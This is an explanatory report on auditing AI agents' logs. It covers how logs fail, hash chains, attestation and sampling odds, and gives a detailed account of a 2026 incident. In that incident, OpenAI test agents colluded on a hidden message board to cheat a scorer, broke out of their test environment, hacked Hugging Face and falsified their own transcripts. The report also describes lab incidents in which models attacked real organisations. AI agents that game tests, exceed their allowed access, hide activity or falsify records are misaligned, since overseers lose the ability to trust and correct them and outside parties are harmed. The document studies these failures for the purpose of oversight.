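Zhao found a more specific gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, including the action requested but not details such as its recipient. A log could record "made a payment" without the payee or the amount and still meet the minimum. The draft also creates no legal duty, so the invented company would have to add these details to its own logging policy.

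### Four ways a log can fail

A reviewer can go wrong with a log for four different reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the event | The warehouse's copy of the agent has no log | Compare the log with a record that somebody else writes | Many actions leave no outside record |
| Somebody deleted or altered the record | An administrator adds a false approval in June | Link the entries in a hash chain and give an outsider the latest hash | The outsider learns that the log changed, but not what it used to contain |
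| The company left the record out of what it handed over | The extract omits preferred suppliers | Let the reviewer search the log directly | The reviewer can search only the systems they know about |
| The reviewer misread a complete record | The reviewer treats a click as informed consent | Agree beforehand on what counts as compliance, and use a second reader | No record shows what the approver understood |

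### Events that never reached the log

A log can have gaps even when nobody meant to hide anything. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of coding agents. In these agents, as in most others, the software around the model both runs the tools and writes the log. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the program refused them all, asked for one, and saved neither the model's message nor its own refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it refused messages for this reason or because a call was invalid. Every entry it saved was true, but nothing in the log showed that anything was missing.

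Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside copy of the same events and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. They also had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second model from another vendor also found none.

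A reviewer can look for such gaps by causing events and then searching the log for them. At the purchasing company, the reviewer could place a dozen test orders, including one that the bank will refuse and one through the warehouse, and see which appear. This would quickly show if a whole type of event is missing, but probably not reveal a fault that occurs only when two updates overlap on a Sunday night.

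### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, and with a good method any change to the data gives a different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each log entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use methods such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand. This toy version has the same structure and uses invented payments. To calculate each entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the payment's amount and approval number, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so we use 0. Unapproved payments have approval number 0.

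| Entry | Amount | Approval number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,100 | 41 | 7 × 0 + 6,100 + 41 = 6,141 | 141 |
| 2 | $7,200 | 0 | 7 × 141 + 7,200 + 0 = 8,187 | 187 |
| 3 | $5,400 | 42 | 7 × 187 + 5,400 + 42 = 6,751 | 751 |

At the end of January, the company sends the last hash, 751, to its outside audit firm. In June an administrator tries to hide the unapproved payment:

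1. The administrator gives entry 2 a false approval number, 43. Its calculation now gives 8,230, so its hash should be 230. The log still contains 187, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice.
2. The administrator therefore replaces the stored hashes as well. Entry 2 gets 230, and entry 3 gets 052, because 7 × 230 + 5,400 + 42 = 7,052. The log is now consistent, and a reviewer who has nothing else to compare it with cannot detect the change.
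3. The audit firm sees that the log ends in 052 and not in 751. Somebody must have changed it since January.

Deleting the $7,200 payment would not work either. The $5,400 payment would then directly follow entry 1, and its hash would be 429 instead of 751, because 7 × 141 + 5,400 + 42 = 6,429.

Now suppose the payment tool never logged the $7,200 payment. The log would already have ended in 429 in January, the audit firm would have received 429, and the two numbers would match in June. The reviewer would read the same two entries as after the deletion, but this time the check would succeed.

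The toy version has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could easily try different false entries until one gave 751. SHA-256 has so many possible values that this is not practical.

Dai and colleagues tested the weakness directly by adding a hash chain to the records of aider, another coding agent, and making the software falsify those records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

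### Keeping hashes and copies outside the company

The example depends on the audit firm holding the hash from January, because without an outside copy, someone with enough privileges could rewrite the whole log unnoticed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, has a function that returns the latest hash so that the company can store it elsewhere.

If the company deposits a hash once a day, an administrator can still rewrite that day's entries before the company sends it. More frequent deposits leave less time for this, but they do not help if an attacker controls the software and writes false entries from the start, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge.

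Several kinds of custodian are possible. Bindschaedler and colleagues think storage that allows no later changes is enough for an internal audit. A third party agreed on by the company and its auditor can run a public register of hashes or issue dated receipts for them. A public blockchain is mainly useful when two organisations are already in dispute and cannot agree on anyone to trust.

The full system of Bindschaedler and colleagues adds little delay, storage or expense. In tests on mostly artificial data, it added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and storing the hashes of 100,000 events on a blockchain cost $2.30. If each of the purchasing agent's 20,000 monthly sessions produced ten events, the company would pay about $4.60 a month to store their hashes. It would pay much more for staff to investigate hashes that do not match.

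A deposited hash is also much less useful than a deposited copy. The audit firm in the example knows that someone changed the log, but it cannot recover the original entry from the number 751. With a full copy, it could see the false approval. But the copy would contain prices, account details and employees' names, which the company may not want or be allowed to send out daily. Encryption offers a compromise. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the company can give an auditor the keys to three events and keep the thousands of others encrypted.

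Companies also have to delete personal data eventually, which seems incompatible with a log that nobody may change. *aiAuthZ* solves this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping their hashes and the decisions they record. A later reviewer can then confirm that the agent made a payment request and see what the system decided, but can no longer read the details. Erasing the contents too soon could therefore remove the details a reviewer most needs.

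### Records missing from the handover

A company can keep a complete log and still give the reviewer an incomplete extract. For example, an engineer may search for payments above $5,000 without realising that payments to preferred suppliers are in a separate table. If entries are numbered consecutively, the reviewer can spot missing ones, but only in the full list, because an extract of large payments will have thousands of gaps anyway.

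It is safer for the reviewer to search the log themselves, with a read-only account. They can then see which tables exist, change the search when a result looks odd, and repeat it after the visit. The reviewer should first count each day's sessions. The developer selling access to the model usually bills by use, so a day with a normal bill but hardly any logged sessions would need an explanation.

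A reviewer with direct access to the logs may still miss entries, because an administrator decides what the reviewer's account can open and the company may have moved old entries to an archive that nobody mentions. The cloud host's list of running machines could reveal an undeclared second agent, but only if the company rented that agent's machine from the same host.

Sometimes a company cannot produce a record. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to authorise every e-mail with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. For one e-mail, the agent's log names no authorisation, and the firm has lost an hour of the separate authorisation log while moving its storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because a missing record does not prove that nobody authorised the e-mail. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate finding.

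That is fair to a firm with bad luck, but it could also reward one that loses its most embarrassing records. The purchasing company could avoid this problem by requiring a stored approval, not just an approval, for each payment above $5,000. A payment without a stored approval would then be a breach whatever the explanation.

### Complete records that readers get wrong

Agent logs are long, so reviewers increasingly use AI models to read them. Dai and colleagues gave three such models the logs of coding tasks and asked what fault the agent had been trying to fix. The models answered correctly in 91%, 74% and 81% of the runs. When given only the final code, none answered correctly in more than 17%.

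They were much worse at judging how good their evidence was. Each model had to support its answers with quoted passages and mark which passages rested on more than the agent's own words. All three overstated the share that did, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An AI model reading the purchasing agent's log might similarly treat the agent's sentence "the manager has approved this" as proof of an approval.

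Dai and colleagues also changed 115 of the records in one place each and asked readers whether somebody had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human readers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The researchers designed the changes to be hard to notice, and the human readers were volunteers, not professional auditors. A trained investigator would probably do better than 37%. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept a log just because it reads smoothly.

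Approvals are especially easy to misread. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent e-mails a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's own software recorded the click, but the firm's separate authorisation server, which issues the permissions that its policy requires, has no permission for that e-mail. A reviewer who accepted the click without checking the server would report compliance and miss the violation. At the purchasing company, a reviewer should look for an approval that names the payee and the amount, in a system the agent cannot write to, although even that would not show whether the approver had read the invoice.

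Written reasoning can also mislead because a model does not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model. The model mentioned in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, without any written mention, 6.5% of the time. Even a complete text log would not contain these signs. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the internal activity too, but a company that only buys access to a model could not provide it.

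### Comparing the log with other people's records

Financial auditors check whether a company's books are complete by starting from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry. They can also start from the books and check that each event happened. The reviewer of the purchasing agent should do both. A payment that appears only in the bank's records points to a missing log entry. If a logged payment is not in the bank's records, it may have failed, or somebody may have invented it.

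A reviewer can check an agent's log of payments against the records that banks already keep. Other kinds of action are harder to check. A supplier has its own copy of an order, and a mail server has a record of each message, but if the agent reads a confidential file on the company's own server, there may be no second record.

Dai and colleagues kept a second record of their coding agents' activity that the agents' software could not write to. A separate program recorded all messages between that software and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers then automatically compared this record with the agent software's own log. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the comparison rules beforehand, they caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text.

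An earlier trial went less smoothly. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. After they extended the exceptions, it flagged only one clean record. A reviewer who applies this method to an unfamiliar log should therefore expect some false alarms. The tasks were also short, at most seven minutes each, and the researchers ran all the systems themselves.

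They also tested what happens when the agent's software gives the model false information as well. In 11 runs, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result appeared in both the log and the record of messages to the model. The researchers caught all 11 only because they had also recorded how the test process ended. A payment tool could cause the same problem by wrongly reporting to the purchasing agent that a manager had approved an invoice. The developer's copy of the conversation would match the company's log, so the reviewer would have to check the approval system to find the error.

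The developer's copy can help reviewers detect whether the company has rewritten its own second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the researchers' own record exactly. Reviewers can use this check today if they request the copies before the provider deletes them.

Comparing records can still leave doubt about who acted. In Zhao's example, the mail server has four e-mails from the agent's account, while the agent's log has three. The agent could have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person could have used the same account. Giving the purchasing agent its own bank account would remove most of this doubt and cost the company very little.

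### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a reviewer check which software a machine is running without relying on an administrator's word. When the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, and the processor signs the hash with a secret key its manufacturer stored in it. If the signed hash matches that of the version the reviewer examined earlier, the machine started the same software.

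Several cloud hosts already rent out machines with this function. The purchasing company could use one to show that the payment tool running in June is the version with the repaired approval check, and that the logging program is the one the reviewer tested.

However, the January update would also have passed this check if the company had registered it as the current version, because attestation confirms which software is running but not whether it works properly. The reviewer must also trust the processor's manufacturer, and learns nothing about machines the company does not mention. An AI developer would need attestation across many thousands of processors, and a reliable count of them, to rule out a hidden copy of a model.

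### The effect of missing violations

Missing records also reduce what a random sample can find. In the earlier example, 20 of 20,000 sessions broke the approval rule, and a sample of about 2,800 had a 95% chance of including at least one. Now suppose that 15 of the 20 are missing from the list. It contains 19,985 sessions, of which only five broke the rule. By the same formula, the chance of finding one is:

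1 − (1 − 2,800/19,985)^5 ≈ 1 − 0.86^5 ≈ 53%

The reviewer has done the same work and sees nothing unusual, but the chance of a false all-clear has risen from 5% to 47%. The table gives the figures for other numbers of missing sessions.

| Violating sessions still on the list | Chance that a sample of 2,800 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | About 2,800 |
| 10 | 78% | About 5,200 |
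| 5 | 53% | About 9,000 |
| 1 | 14% | About 19,000 |
| 0 | 0% | No sample is large enough |

Comparing the log with the bank's records would be a better way to solve this than reading another 6,200 sessions. If all 20 violations involved payments above $5,000, the reviewer could match the bank's list of 400 such payments against the 385 in the log and find the 15 missing ones. They would still have to ask whether anybody approved those payments.

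Showing that a violation occurred requires less evidence than showing that none did. Zhao proves this under some simplifying assumptions, including that the outside records are accurate. A reviewer can disprove the claim "a person approves every large payment" with one authenticated large payment and a complete list of approvals that omits it. To support the claim, the reviewer needs records that would have revealed any violation. If the company could have made an unapproved large payment without changing anything the reviewer can see, no method of reading those records can justify concluding that no violation occurred.

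### How much a clean review should reassure

A clean review can still lower the estimated chance of a serious problem, and a simple calculation shows by how much. The inputs in this section are invented. Suppose that before the review, an outsider puts the chance of a serious problem with the purchasing agent at 30%. The review would catch such a problem 80% of the time, and it always comes back clean when there isn't one.

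Imagine 100 companies like this one. Thirty have a serious problem, and the review catches 24 of them and misses six. The other 70 have no problem. That makes 76 clean reviews, and six of those companies, about 8%, have a serious problem anyway. In general, if p is the chance of a problem before the review and c is the chance that the review would catch it, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

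p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

A weaker review that catches only 30% of serious problems misses 21 of the 30 companies that have them. It then gives 91 companies a clean result, and about 23% of those results are wrong. The outsider's estimate was 30% before the review, so they learn rather little from a clean result, even if the report is as long and confident as the stronger review's.

The missing sessions have the same effect. Suppose a serious problem means the 20 violations in the example. A reviewer who believes the list is complete would assume a 95% chance of catching the problem and, after a clean sample, conclude that the remaining risk is about 2%. If 15 of the violations are missing from the list, the remaining risk is actually about 17%.

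The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the review would catch a problem if there were one, because companies with problems may well have worse logs than average. For example, the update that removed the approval check could also have stopped the payment tool from logging the payments it should have held. A reviewer who has seen good logs at ten well-run companies could therefore overestimate the chance of catching a problem at an eleventh.

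A second review may not help. If it were independent of the first and also caught 30% of problems, another clean result would lower the risk from about 23% to 17%. If the second reviewer only rereads the same incomplete log, the risk stays close to 23%. Checking the bank's records would be a better use of the money.

Planting problems is one way to measure how often reviewers catch them. Zhao suggests taking a set of records with known violations, deleting entries or whole logs, and counting how often a reviewer reaches the right verdict, including "undecidable" where the evidence is insufficient. Zhao has not yet run this test. The purchasing company could run a small version by having its internal auditors plant 20 harmless violations before the outside firm arrives. If the firm found six, the company would have a rough basis for the 30% figure, although planted violations may be easier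 or harder to find than real ones.

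## What reviews of real agent incidents could and could not establish

Planted violations only test whether reviewers can find the kinds of problem someone thought to plant. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI and a small outside team had to work out what had happened. Both published their reports on August 26. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside team's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

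### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff had several chances to stop the agents before the breach. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes these warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. It also saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can attack software, and noticed that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
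- Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents brought down an internal service. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weakness the agents had used, and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents were still looking for ways out, and a few minutes after midnight UTC they reached the internet again through a different weakness.

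OpenAI writes that the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when they dealt with the July outage. The staff who handled the June alert had known about the board for more than a week, so at least part of the failure was in internal reporting.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. After a new internal alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and on July 20 the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI had recorded its agents' activity throughout, but for nine days nobody there had a reason to look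 for Hugging Face in the records.

### The outside investigation

According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on July 29 and began that evening.

The agreement covered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators were to establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the design of the test had contributed.

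The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned corrections. METR had recently proposed a broader kind of inquiry, in which investigators would also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies addressed those causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months and thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

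OpenAI at first planned a visit of two days. It then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days on site:

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts at first, later about 285; the message board's full 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day | Too little time and too much doubt about the records for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | The investigators estimated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
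| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | They could reconstruct most of the events and learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

Each transcript was the activity log of one agent's run and included the model's written reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

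#### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check what this selection missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the activity.

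OpenAI then ran a simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board, and supplied this larger set. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and probably identified the agent behind another six, leaving one unidentified. If agents outside the set had written 5% of all messages, a sample of 100 would have contained at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. The investigators' estimate that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages is therefore plausible. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps or ended early.

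This is the same method as comparing the purchasing agent's log with the bank's payments. It worked because the board was a second record of the same events. However, the board also came from OpenAI, which had copied it after agents gained control of parts of its systems. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

The reviewers could check much less for the days before July 6, when OpenAI's repair had wiped the earlier message board. They saw only one transcript from that time and otherwise relied on OpenAI's attestation that nothing critical to the incident was missing.

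On August 3, the investigators offered to continue with the smaller set if they could describe its limits, and OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take much longer. Without the later measurement showing that the set covered only 30% of the activity, they might have published a report based on it.

### Why AI agents did most of the reading

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. If each transcript had only two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one and 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, to read them all. Three investigators with six days on site could read only a tiny fraction of the text.

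The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These "analysis agents" searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote summaries. The investigators read the passages the agents selected and some chosen at random. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

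Wijk and colleagues report several problems with the quality of the work. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

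Some of the counts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the final search, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring. A reader who sees only one of these percentages could easily mistake it for a measurement that doesn't depend on the wording.

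It was also awkward that the investigators relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to describe the attack, because that model accounted for about 5% of the agents in it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts outside the company or bring a competitor's model in-house.

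Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could absorb. For example, the investigators had no time to read much of the results on team structures or large joint projects.

The investigators still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI agents. Their most reliable results are probably the ones they could check against other evidence. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They had no comparable way to check their conclusions about an agent's motives.

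### What the two reports established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the main message board between July 8 and 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are well supported, although the figure of 700 comes from how the analysis agents classified the agents' activity.

The investigators concluded that the attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat on ExploitGym. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents searched Hugging Face mainly for information about the scorer, according to Wijk and colleagues.

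Hugging Face's investigators formed a different impression from the roughly 17,600 actions they recovered, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They thought the attacker was looking for test materials and reference solutions, and they wrote of "an agent", where OpenAI's records showed hundreds. They had good evidence of what happened on their own servers, but they could not determine from it how many agents were involved or what those agents had written to each other.

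The outside team's evidence on motive is less clear than its summary. An analysis agent labelled the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack. Each agent could have several reasons, and 97 showed interest in the scorer while 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' work. When the analysis agent had to choose a main reason for each, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' work for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and often found the two motives hard to tell apart.

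They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified what the record showed about some of their commands. All the cases they saw were small and obvious tests. An earlier search for deception, part of which covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, had missed these cases. If 7% of transcripts contain a falsified entry, a random sample of 10 will include none about 48% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 11% of the time. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so 7% is better understood as a minimum.

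Neither report fully explains why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27. The outside team's terms did not allow it to examine the company's response. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to earlier action, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, objects that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The employees' reasoning is probably the more serious omission, because OpenAI can only correct a decision if it understands why people made it.

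#### Payment, redaction and independence

METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI let them quote 30 passages of the models' original reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but it is more useful than no statement because the investigators could have refused to make it.

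OpenAI commented on several drafts between August 2 and August 24. The investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators write that this affected some of their judgement calls. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators after an accident. They still stand by their conclusions. OpenAI gave them more data after they showed that the first set was inadequate. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), so it could not carry out many such investigations at once.

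### Other incidents in the same summer

Less is public about the other incidents, and in several of them the organisation that ran the test also wrote the account of what went wrong. OpenAI (2026) described two of these cases on August 4. One took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the other at Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers.

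| Incident | Who raised the alarm | Who held the main records | When others learned of it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an internal OpenAI service, from June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring, on June 27 and July 5 | OpenAI | The software's maker on July 6; the public by August 26 | METR and Redwood saw one transcript |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The public on July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | METR and Redwood, on the agents' behaviour |
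| AISI's test, from July 25 | AISI's security monitoring, on July 28 | AISI | OpenAI on August 3; the public by August 4 | OpenAI relied on AISI's findings |
| Irregular's test | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | Irregular | The public by August 4 | Irregular was still auditing its own test |

AISI stopped its test within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond their instructions. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI also said its own work may have contributed, because it had given the agents internet access without clearly telling them what they could use it for. An admission like this makes an account more believable, but it does not replace an outside check.

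Irregular told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave it access. The test's fictional target had the same address as a real website, and the model attacked the real website. Irregular reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment, but OpenAI does not name those developers.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. The public learned about the earliest of these tests at least three months after it took place. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found that its AI systems had hacked into places they should not have.

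The delays ranged from days to months and depended on more than honesty. Hugging Face and AISI noticed quickly because they monitored their own networks. A deploying organisation can do the same without access to the model. For example, the invented purchasing company could ask its bank for an alert whenever the agent makes an unusual payment.

### How agents differ from staff under review

An inspector who interviews twelve office employees can hope that one of them will mention a problem, but this is less likely with agents. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about the cheating or the attack, and found between three and six, none of which raised the alarm. Many agents had recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but almost all continued. Reviewers who relied on complaints would have learned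 nothing from the roughly 1,200 participants.

The agents also divided the work, so a single transcript could be misleading. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from that agent, directly or indirectly. A reviewer who read only one of those nine transcripts might see a harmless-looking experiment and miss its purpose. If the purchasing company had separate agents for choosing suppliers, placing orders and paying invoices, its reviewer would need to follow an order through all three.

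The reasoning a model writes as it acts can leave out the cause of the action. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which could explain why so many agents joined in, whatever reasons they wrote down. An OpenAI researcher suggested this explanation to the outside team, but the team's scope did not include investigating it. Employees also give incomplete explanations, but a reviewer can question them again when new evidence appears, whereas the investigators could not question the deactivated model. Even if they had been able to run the same model again, they would only have seen what it does in a similar situation.

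Another difficulty is that agents can behave differently in a test. OpenAI points out that the agents in the incident ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. We therefore shouldn't assume that a customer's agent would do the same, but this does not establish that the products are safe. The agents also tried to make their transcripts look right to a scorer they expected, which did not exist. Employees may also tidy a file before an inspection, but hundreds of them would probably not develop and share methods for falsifying it within days.

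Finally, a system can change before a review of it is finished. Between the attack and the outside report, OpenAI shut down the test, the main model and much of the affected infrastructure. The report is good evidence about July but could not show whether the system in use on August 26 was safe. Fixing the old fault had not been enough in early July, when agents found another route within a day of restarting.

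### Follow-up after the breach

The outside investigators could not assess OpenAI's corrections, so the company wrote its own list. Its main actions and promises, together with the public evidence for them, were:

| Action or promise | Date or status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down ExploitGym | July 20 | OpenAI's account |
| Shut down the main model and its close relatives | July 23–29 | OpenAI's account; the outside team could not use the main model |
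| Monitor written reasoning wherever a model has tools | Expanding in August, with full coverage as the goal | OpenAI's account; outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation |
| Alert staff within 30 minutes, and pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 | Described as current practice in August, with the first limit as a goal | OpenAI's account, which California disputes in part |
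| Decide which behaviour staff must report upwards and who may order a pause | In development in August | OpenAI's account |
| Review how outside testers run risky tests | Promised on August 4 for "the coming weeks" | OpenAI's account |

OpenAI also used outside advisers to validate key findings, including the security company CrowdStrike, which it describes as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. Such experts can be thorough, but they work for the company and do not usually publish what they find. OpenAI says its safety governance bodies have reviewed the corrections, but it does not give their conclusions.

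An outside assessor could easily test OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The assessor could run the monitor on the July transcripts and count the alerts and how many were false alarms. A good result would only show that the monitor works on a known incident, and agents might behave differently next time.

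A real incident may already have tested the alert procedure. On September 20, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection had improved since July, but the response was much slower than the new procedure required. In August, OpenAI was still building the tools to stop a test automatically when nobody answered an alert.

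### Evidence under legal pressure

All the outside work on the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI's invitation. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body that controls its own report and has the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. If companies would not agree, the commenter thought the law should require such investigations after sufficiently severe incidents.

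In October 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta used an existing power to serve OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. On November 16 he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and the second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

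California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the suit began. If both figures use the same definition, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents. NPR reports that the higher number is also more than outside researchers had discovered. The METR and Redwood team could not have found that number because other incidents were outside its agreement.

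The number comes from OpenAI's own count and does not mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks. In one of the cases the state cites, OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach. To judge the total, an outsider would need the date, a description and the consequences of each incident.

California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the investigation. Incidents at other companies give some support to OpenAI's claim that the problem is shared, but they do not rebut the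 allegation that it withheld evidence.

The financial penalties could be modest. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about as much as the outside investigators spent on AI analysis. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to obey an order against repeating it.

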